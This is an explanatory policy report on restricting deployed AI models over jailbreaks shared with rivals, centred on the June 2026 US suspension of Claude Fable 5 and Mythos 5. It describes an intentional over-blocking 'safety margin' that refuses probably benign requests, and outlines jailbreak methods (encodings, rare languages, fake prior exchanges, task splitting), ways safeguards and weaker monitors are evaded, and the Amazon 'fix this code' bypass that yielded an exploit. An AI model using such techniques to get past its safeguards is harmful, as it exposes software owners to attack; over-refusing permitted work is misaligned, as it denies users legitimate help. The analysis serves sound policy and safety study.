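# When to Restrict a Deployed AI Model over a Safety Weakness Its Competitors Share

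## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the ways a deployed model can be restricted

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past the safeguards meant to stop it from giving harmful help. The developers of the leading models all build such safeguards, and outsiders keep finding ways around them. When someone finds a jailbreak in a deployed model, its developer or a government has to decide whether to limit access to the model, and how far. If a competitor's model will give the same help, withdrawing one model may not hinder an attacker, and the company that has to withdraw its model will ask why its rivals didn't have to do the same.

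In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic took both offline for everyone for about 18 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company objected that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. The strength of that objection depends on what a jailbreak unlocks, what "the same" means, and what else the government could have ordered.

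### What a jailbreak unlocks

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), places jailbreaks among the attacks in which a model's own user writes prompts to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. "Bypass" is another word for jailbreak. In indirect prompt injection, by contrast, an outsider plants instructions in something the model will process, such as a web page, and the user may be the victim.

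Jailbreak techniques are often simple. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A user can write the request in Morse code, or in a language that is scarce in training data, such as Swahili. A user can also begin with a series of invented exchanges in which the assistant answers harmful questions, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and request each in a separate conversation. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones.

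A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. "Universal" refers to the range of requests the technique unblocks on one model, and the same technique may or may not work on other models.

Universal jailbreaks are hard to rule out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI later needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards,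 but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

A narrow jailbreak can still be serious if a single answer reveals, for example, an unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks lets assessors raise the score of a narrow technique for this reason.

### How safeguards work in layers

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Developers layer several safeguards. To see how they fit together, suppose someone asks a model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

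If a developer offers a model only to customers it has vetted, an attacker who wants ransomware may not get access. If the attacker does get access, a classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs) may block the request. If the classifier misses it, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. If the model starts to comply, a classifier may block the answer. If the attacker still gets the ransomware, monitoring may detect the exchange later, and the developer can close the account. Anthropic describes Fable 5's safeguards as access controls, classifiers, safety training and offline monitoring. The company also required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks after they happened.

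All of these layers leak, each in its own way.

- *Refusal training* lags behind attackers. Developers construct attacks and train the model to handle them, but they need an example of a failure before they can train against it. Bengio and colleagues call the result a cat-and-mouse game, and cite a project that crowdsourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.
- *Classifiers* have to sort requests that look alike. A programmer checking her own code for holes and a burglar looking for a way in may type the same sentence.
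- *Monitoring* works after the fact, misses some kinds of misuse, and can get honest safety researchers banned.
- *Access limits* keep out legitimate users along with the attackers.

Anthropic responded to the sorting problem by over-blocking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but that the classifiers block anyway, so that fewer harmful ones slip past. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that users would find this frustrating. A jailbreak that reaches only requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, and never the core harmful behaviour, is what the company calls "minor", a category below the narrow harmful jailbreak. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in that category, an important judgement that it made about its own product.

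Engineers call stacking imperfect safeguards "defence in depth". *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a stack stops most of what would pass through one. Sometimes, though, the holes line up. AISI points out that an attacker can converse with a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot follow. The same trick then defeats both layers, and the problem gets worse as the main model becomes more capable.

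AISI also found that safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. Across the models in one public attack competition, general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Resistance depended mostly on how much work a developer had put into its defences. Two equally capable models can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist attack, and the developer of the weaker one could usually have chosen to defend it better.

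### Three things "shared" can mean

A shared vulnerability is a weakness that lets users get comparable harmful help from several developers' models, whether or not the same prompt works on each. People arguing about whether to restrict a model use the phrase more loosely, switching between three claims that support different decisions.

Sometimes the claim is that *the same prompt* works on several models. This is the easiest version to check, since a tester only has to paste the prompt into each one. Attackers can also develop such prompts deliberately, by looking for flaws in a model they have downloaded, where no provider is watching, and then trying them on similar models that they can reach only through a company's servers. A prompt that works on every model is a reason to warn all the developers privately and at the same time, because each has something to fix and publication would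 expose them all. An order against one developer leaves the prompt working on the other developers' models. But a shared prompt is poor evidence that the models are equally dangerous, because it might produce an expert's attack plan on one and a crude sketch on another.

A developer may instead claim that the same harmful help is available elsewhere, by whatever route. If so, restricting one model may achieve little, because an attacker can move to another. Capability gain is the term for what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5, reporting that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that had alarmed the government. Anthropic ran those tests itself, and by its account the government's letter gave no specifics to compare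 them with. Even if the results are right, they cover only the handful of flaws in one report. A stronger model might do better than the others on harder software, so the argument needs evidence about the whole range of what the jailbreak unlocks.

If rival models give the same help without a jailbreak, their developers have decided to allow that kind of request. Nobody has broken the rivals' safeguards, and the disagreement is over which requests a model should allow.

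The loosest claim is that enough effort can defeat *every safeguard*. The evidence for it is strong, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can achieve perfect resistance today. But the claim can't justify restricting a particular model, because it applies to every model on the market. Nor is it a good excuse for a developer, since it would excuse even one whose model can be broken with a trick that anyone can look up. It also leaves out how much effort an attack takes. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The other took more than 7 hours and an entirely new jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives a similar spread among the latest models of different providers, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Both of the systems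 AISI tested were vulnerable, but a regulator who considered only that would miss the difference that matters most to an attacker with limited time.

### From one blocked request to withdrawal

A restriction is any limit on access to a deployed model. A developer can impose one on its own initiative or because a government orders it. Roughly from mildest to harshest, the options are:

1. **Blocking one kind of request.** The developer trains a classifier to catch the behaviour that the jailbreak exposed. Everyone keeps the model, and some users find that it now turns down harmless requests.
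2. **Suspending accounts.** The developer cuts off people whom it catches misusing the model. This does nothing about those it has not caught.
3. **Routing requests to a weaker model.** The user still gets an answer, from a model that can do less damage. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.
4. **Limiting access to vetted users.** Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.
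5. **Limiting access by country or nationality.** The limit shuts out whole populations, nearly all of them innocent, and does not touch an attacker who holds the right passport.
6. **Returning to an earlier version.** All users lose what the newer model could do. The step helps only if the older version lacks either the weakness or the dangerous ability.
7. **Withdrawal.** The developer ends access for all users, temporarily or for good.

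This ranking is only approximate, because a measure can be harsher in practice than on paper. The June 2026 order was written as a nationality limit. Anthropic says it shut off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A developer that already had identity checks could have complied with the same order and kept most of its customers. Measures can also be combined. Developers usually use blocking and routing together, and they can withdraw a model from the public while vetted users keep it.

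None of the seven measures works on downloaded copies of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. All seven depend on requests passing through the developer's own servers, and someone running a downloaded copy sends no requests there. The developer cannot see the prompts, has no account to close, and can publish a repaired version but cannot be sure people will install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined attacker can find a copy saved or uploaded elsewhere. The safeguards inside the copy are also weak, because users can cheaply train away the model's refusals and switch off any classifier that came with it.

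This limits what restricting a hosted model can achieve. AISI cited estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap stays about the same, withdrawing a leading hosted model can delay wide access to a dangerous ability by months but cannot prevent it. The delay may still be useful, since defenders can use the time to repair their systems.

### Proportionality and consistency

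Proportionality requires that a measure serve its aim, go no further than needed, and not do more harm than good. Lawyers divide it into tests of suitability, necessity and balance, whose exact wording varies between legal systems. Consistency requires that a regulator treat developers in relevantly similar positions alike and give reasons for any difference in treatment.

Suppose a town has four cinemas with the same make of fire door. An inspector finds that the door sticks at one of them, and the council closes that cinema. Closing it is *suitable* if it makes people safer, which is doubtful if the audience goes to another cinema with the same door. It is *necessary* only if nothing milder would work as well, and posting a steward at the door might. It passes the test of *balance* if the danger it removes outweighs the lost trade and the inconvenience to the audience. The owner will complain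 that it is inconsistent to leave the other three open, but the council might have a good reason to treat them differently despite the shared door. For example, this cinema might seat 800 and the others 50, so a stuck door there could kill far more people.

The other three doors raise two objections to the closure that are easy to confuse. One is that the closure will not work, because customers will face the same danger across the street. The other is that it is unfair to the owner. Either can be true without the other. If the other cinemas are sold out, the closure does protect people, but the owner can still ask why only his cinema was closed.

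The council would be consistent if it closed all four cinemas or none, so it has to choose by weighing the danger against the harm closure would do. Anthropic argued in June that applying the order's standard to every company would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. If that is right, it is a reason against restricting everyone, but it doesn't settle whether Fable 5 was like the cinema with 800 seats.

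## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and took both offline that Friday evening. The two shared an underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had lighter safeguards and went to vetted users from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations early access so that they can find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

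Anthropic split the model into two versions because of its skill at hacking. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It says Fable 5 gives the public no such unique ability because safeguards restrict it. Anyone who bypassed all of those safeguards would in effect be using Mythos 5.

Officials knew the launch was coming. Anthropic says the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards beforehand, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios) cites another source close to the company who made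 a weaker claim, that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected.

### The Amazon report

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and was among the first Glasswing partners. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and found that they could bypass its safeguards by presenting requests for security work in a certain form. According to Anthropic's account of 30 June, Fable 5 then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

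Amazon would not confirm to reporters that it had run the tests. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who has given the fullest outside description of it. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers had used publicly catalogued flaws and code in which they had planted flaws themselves. The report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. It also described a multi-stage process in which the model's output could help someone find a flaw and write test scripts, which could then become working proof that the flaw was exploitable.

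It is less clear how the White House learned of the bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed reconstruction. It reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. If this account is right, Jassy, whose warning set off the order against Anthropic, also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers.

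Other news outlets gave different accounts. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night specifically to share the report, and that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. According to the Financial Times, as relayed in *The Once and Future Fable 3*, Jassy discussed only broader concerns about AI. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the Washington Examiner, reported that officials decided on the restriction after meeting Jassy and that President Trump approved it soon afterwards.

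Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls as head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, played down the call. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, and he neither confirmed nor denied that Jassy had raised the alarm. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the department. If officials first heard of the bypass on Thursday, they had about a day to evaluate it before the order went out. They could have been evaluating the model itself for much longer, since they had helped to test it before launch.

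### Friday 12 June

An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it would not specify. Herrera and Nolan report that the government gave Anthropic a choice between repairing the jailbreak and removing the models.

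Anthropic did neither within the 90 minutes. Its executives argued that the bypass was relatively simple, that people could get the same results from other models, and that it did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

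Some later summaries, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), say the letter gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to comply. The letter allowed no grace period. By the Anthropic source's timeline, the 90-minute deadline was part of the earlier telephone demand and expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived.

### What Lutnick wrote and what he left out

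The government did not publish the letter. Bloomberg obtained a copy and, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published it on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a given export. The letter, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic "until further notice" to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick explained how to apply and warned that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

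Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy or obtain the models, according to Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy of the letter. Bloomberg wrote that the same letter gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both descriptions are fair, because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the export rules are about but offered no facts to show that these models posed it.

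The Harvard Law Review essay lists two gaps in Lutnick's justification for the order. He did not explain which uses by military intelligence the models made possible. He also relied on a rule about a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered the citizens of every foreign country, so a British hospital needed the same licence as a Russian spy agency.

None of these descriptions of the letter mentions a jailbreak, Amazon or safeguards. The claim that the bypass led to the order comes from Anthropic, unnamed officials and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration and publicly defended the order that weekend. The claim is probably right, since people on both sides of the dispute make it. But a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards does not by itself explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with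 fewer safeguards because Anthropic trusted them. The risk Lutnick named fits Mythos 5 better, because the model's danger depends mainly on who has access.

### Why everyone lost access

Read literally, the order still allowed American citizens to use both models, but Anthropic could not separate them from other users. Under the export rules, a "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. Giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export."

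Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking access from foreign countries, as it already did for adversaries of the United States. It had no way to distinguish a French engineer visiting Chicago from an American at the next desk. The order left no time to build one, and a mistake could bring criminal penalties, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

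Officials may well have wanted this outcome. Earlier on Friday they had asked Anthropic to take the models down, without distinguishing between Americans and foreigners. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). According to *The Once and Future Fable 3*, the Wall Street Journal received official confirmation that the order was meant to force a complete takedown. If these reports are accurate, the government used a nationality rule to get the withdrawal it wanted, and it would be a mistake to judge the order as a measure against foreigners that accidentally caught Americans too.

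### Anthropic's statement and its tests on other models

Anthropic responded the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It said it would comply, called the order a probable misunderstanding and apologised to customers. It objected to recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow potential jailbreak. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence, though Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts, and that this order did not meet those standards.

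The statement said the bypass had turned up "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It did not mention that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. Writing exploit code is closer to an attack than finding a weakness is, so the first public account made the bypass sound less serious than the later one did.

By 30 June Anthropic had also published the results of trying to reproduce the Amazon findings on other models. It reported two results:

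- Many less capable models could also find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic named three of them: Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8.
- Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single vulnerability. Anthropic named eight: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

The second result is more striking because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. If Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit, then the most alarming item in the Amazon report required far less capability than that which had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.

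These results come from tests that Anthropic designed and ran itself, with a very valuable product at stake, and nobody independent has published a replication. Its post does not give the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates, so "could" might mean on the first try or once in fifty. Nor does it say whether the testers pointed the models towards the faulty code, which would have made the task much easier. It also claims the first result for "many" models and the second for "every" one, without saying whether any model failed to find the vulnerabilities.

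Some of the flaws in the Amazon researchers' material were already public, so a model might have read about them in training. Recognising a well-known flaw does not show that a model can find an unknown one. This equally weakens the Amazon report as evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous and Anthropic's tests as evidence that the other models match it.

Moussouris, the outside expert who read the report, agreed with Anthropic that it showed ordinary defensive work. Her agreement supports the company's reading, but it is not a replication of the tests.

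### How the order ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's staff met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the two sides had reached an impasse.

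On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick questions that show how little the government had explained. In their letter, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other public models had the same capability. They asked when officials had first raised concerns with Anthropic, and whether officials had given the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would get the restriction lifted and who would decide.

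The government relented in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress", as quoted in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the order. Lutnick kept the right to adjust the controls "should circumstances change", according to the copy of the letter that the Washington Examiner obtained for *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

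On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, with a new classifier aimed at the Amazon technique. Access to Mythos 5 was still limited to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating to restore access for its other partners.

In a post quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick again raised diversion, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In another, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". According to Spencer Fane's summary, his letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards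 for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so.

### What remains in dispute

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, and that Fable 5 identified some flaws and wrote one exploit. They also agree that the government asked Anthropic to act, that Anthropic kept the models available, and that the order followed within hours. They disagree about what the government asked for, how much the bypass mattered, and why officials reacted as they did.

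Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". The blogger thezvi reproduces the post in *American Government Takes Down Claude* and asks what "fix" meant. Anthropic could block one technique, and later did, but no developer could promise that nobody would find another. AISI had broken every system it had tested, which suggests that somebody would. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts that officials in the later talks insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass.

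The Anthropic source's account includes an order to take the models down but no option to repair them. Anthropic's posts of 12 and 30 June mention neither the telephone demand nor the deadline, so they do not directly answer Sacks. If Anthropic had only 90 minutes to "repair or remove" the models, removal may have been its only option, unless engineers could have improvised a crude block. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, so the company had more than 90 minutes to work on a repair, even if it did not yet know that the government considered one urgent.

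The disagreement over how serious the bypass was has little to do with what happened in Amazon's tests. Sacks called the model a cyber weapon and considered any failure of its safeguards serious. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had produced and found no Mythos-level capability. The company also reports that researchers at CAISI, which Kessler named when a congresswoman asked who had assessed the risk, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that report is correct, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. Both judgments could be right, because strong safeguards might still be too weak for a model this capable, but the government has not published an assessment that would show whether CAISI reasoned that way. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in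 August, a group of senators still described the ground for the order as "an undisclosed national security concern later described as a narrow jailbreak finding".

Officials also had reasons to distrust Anthropic that predated the bypass. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk", which barred its models from military work, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the order. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the denial harder to believe when he celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) observed that the government's silence about its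 reasons invited this kind of speculation.

Officials also objected to who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The firm that some news outlets named has denied any link to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. That would explain why Lutnick wrote about diversion to foreign military intelligence, and why the order covered Mythos 5.

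The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June suggested that the government also wanted the models offline until it had hardened its own systems. In that case, even a perfect repair that Friday afternoon would not have been enough. But Sacks said that weekend that the administration would lift the control once Anthropic fixed the safety issue. By 30 June Anthropic had blocked the technique, and the government had also had two and a half weeks to work on its defences, so the timing fits either explanation.

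## The case for restricting a model until its safeguard is repaired

Anthropic itself said its strongest models were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for fear of misuse. The company claimed the model could find severe flaws in "every major operating system and web browser", including one that had gone unnoticed for almost thirty years. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, and justified the release by citing its safeguards.

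The case for the June order is that a developer who relies on safeguards to justify releasing a dangerous model owes it to the public to make them work. If someone gets past one, the developer has to repair it, however small the breach and whatever its rivals are doing. When the capability behind the safeguard could cause grave harm, officials can't wait for proof that it has. Unlike a serious attack, a restriction can also be reversed a few weeks later.

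### Sacks's account

Officials mostly made this case anonymously and in fragments to reporters. The main public statement is a post on X by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, on Saturday 13 June. Sacks wrote that he had spoken to people inside and outside government and was setting out "what I believe to be true", according to the text in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The post is therefore good evidence of how the administration saw the dispute, but weaker evidence of what anyone said on Friday's calls.

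Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denies that he refused. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He also said the government had acted "reluctantly" and that the problem "should be easily resolved".

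His sharpest criticism was that Anthropic had contradicted itself. He said the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. New Kerala's *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026) quotes him as finding it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could then say that a jailbreak of such a weapon wasn't serious.

Officials were entitled to take Anthropic's warnings at face value, because Anthropic knew more than anyone about what the model could do. But the warnings were about the model with its safeguards off, so nobody could infer from them how much of that ability the Amazon bypass released. Anthropic could consistently believe both that Mythos was dangerous and that this bypass was trivial.

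Sacks had repeatedly accused Anthropic of fear-mongering about AI to win favourable regulation (Fortune, 2026). If the company had been exaggerating the danger, the bypass mattered less than he now claimed. Still, an official who doubts a warning can reasonably act on it if wrongly ignoring it would do great harm.

### Other defenders of the order

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, publicly backed the order that weekend. She wrote that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", a reference to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy White House chief of staff, claimed that Anthropic had abandoned its guardrails as soon as they became commercially inconvenient. This is an overstatement because Fable 5's guardrails were still running and had blocked the Amazon researchers' first request.

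Unnamed officials complained mainly about Anthropic's attitude. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports one official's complaint that the company had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough, given what the two sides had expected before the launch. Officials at Commerce, the Treasury and the White House felt that deeper engagement would have spared the company the order. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said "our hands were tied", though the same article attributes much of the breakdown to personal dislike.

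Few independent security researchers seem to have taken the government's side. Codenotary, a security vendor, did so in *Why the U.S. Government Was Right to Suspend Anthropic's Mythos 5* (2026), a two-minute post oddly dated a week before the order. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that dozens of practitioners thought the order misguided. They had a good reply to the claim that the bypass had already produced something alarming, but a weaker one to the claim that it might do so next time.

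### What a small breach can hide

*The Once and Future Fable 3*, by the blogger thezvi, states the best case for the order with an analogy before arguing against it. A bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The zoo would be foolish to respond that rabbits eat flowers every night and nobody closes the park over them. People should worry because the bear got out, and the two flowers are very little evidence of what it might do next.

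The same reasoning applies to two models that give identical answers. Suppose hacking tasks are rated by difficulty from 1 to 10, and a small model can complete tasks up to level 4 and a large one up to level 9. If researchers find a bypass for each model and test both on a level 3 task, both succeed and their outputs look the same, because the task is too easy to show the difference in their abilities.

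Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the large model's bypass also works on its hardest tasks, and that a level 9 attack does a thousand times as much damage as a level 4 attack. The expected damage from the large model is then 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 times that of a level 4 attack. The small model can do no more damage than one level 4 attack, even if its bypass works on every task. The large model's expected damage is therefore at least 100 times the small model's, even though its bypass probably doesn't work on its hardest tasks.

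This is a serious problem for Anthropic's claim that rival models could do the same. The company's published tests gave other models the tasks that Fable 5 had already done. Those tests would have had the same results whether the bypass worked only on easy tasks or also on the hardest ones.

The Amazon technique shows how an innocent-looking request might extend that far. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read the report, says Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review some code for security issues, but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". An attacker could give the model someone else's software and compare the repaired version with the original to find the flaw. The attacker would gain nothing from this if the flaws were already well known, but if the model could repair undiscovered flaws in a widely used browser, its repairs would reveal them to the attacker.

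Thezvi replies that the attacker would still have to build the exploit, and so would gain nothing over using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. He is right that an attacker who gets only a list of repairs would still have that work to do, but knowing where an undiscovered flaw lies is already valuable. Whether this technique would get Fable 5 to reveal such flaws is a factual question.

The calculation depends on the one-in-ten odds. At one in a million, the large model's expected damage falls to a thousandth of a level 4 attack, and the argument gives no reason to restrict it. Some news reports imply far higher odds. Fox Business wrote that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. In Axios's first account of the takedown, sources described access only to "portions" of Mythos. Moussouris's description of the report supports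 neither version.

Thezvi proposes an experiment to test whether the bypass releases the hidden ability. Testers would choose real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would attack the software through Fable 5, using the Amazon technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the Fable 5 attacker does no better, the bypass probably isn't releasing the hidden ability. One failed attempt wouldn't prove much, so the testers would need several pieces of software and more than one attacker.

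The government was well placed to run such a test because its testers had worked with Fable 5 before launch. The argument from hidden capability is therefore a strong reason to test the model quickly, but it supports a restriction only while the test runs, or afterward if the results are bad.

### Acting before there is proof

Defenders of the order would say that even a short test leaves the public exposed. Someone who uses a model to find a security flaw in a hospital's software doesn't announce it, and the hospital may not learn of it until the attacker locks its files. Requiring proof of harm before restricting the model would therefore mean waiting until someone is harmed.

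Anthropic could monitor for misuse in the meantime, but attacks using the Amazon technique would be hard to pick out. In its 12 June statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company said it relied on thorough monitoring to catch successful attacks quickly. If an attack used an unusual prompt, engineers could search the 30 days of customer data that the company kept and see who had used it. But programmers constantly ask models to fix code, so a search for the Amazon technique would return an enormous amount of legitimate work along with any attacks.

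One argument for restricting the model is that a restriction can be reversed. If officials restrict a model that turns out to be safe, they can restore access, as they did with Fable 5 after 18 days. But if they leave a dangerous model online, someone may use it to break into a power company, and restricting the model afterwards won't undo the damage.

Copying a model's abilities is another irreversible harm. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the order came partly from a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such a group could train its own model on Mythos's answers, a technique called distillation, and would keep that model after losing access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in its talks about the jailbreak.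 Repairing Fable 5's safeguards also wouldn't address this concern, which is about who could use Mythos.

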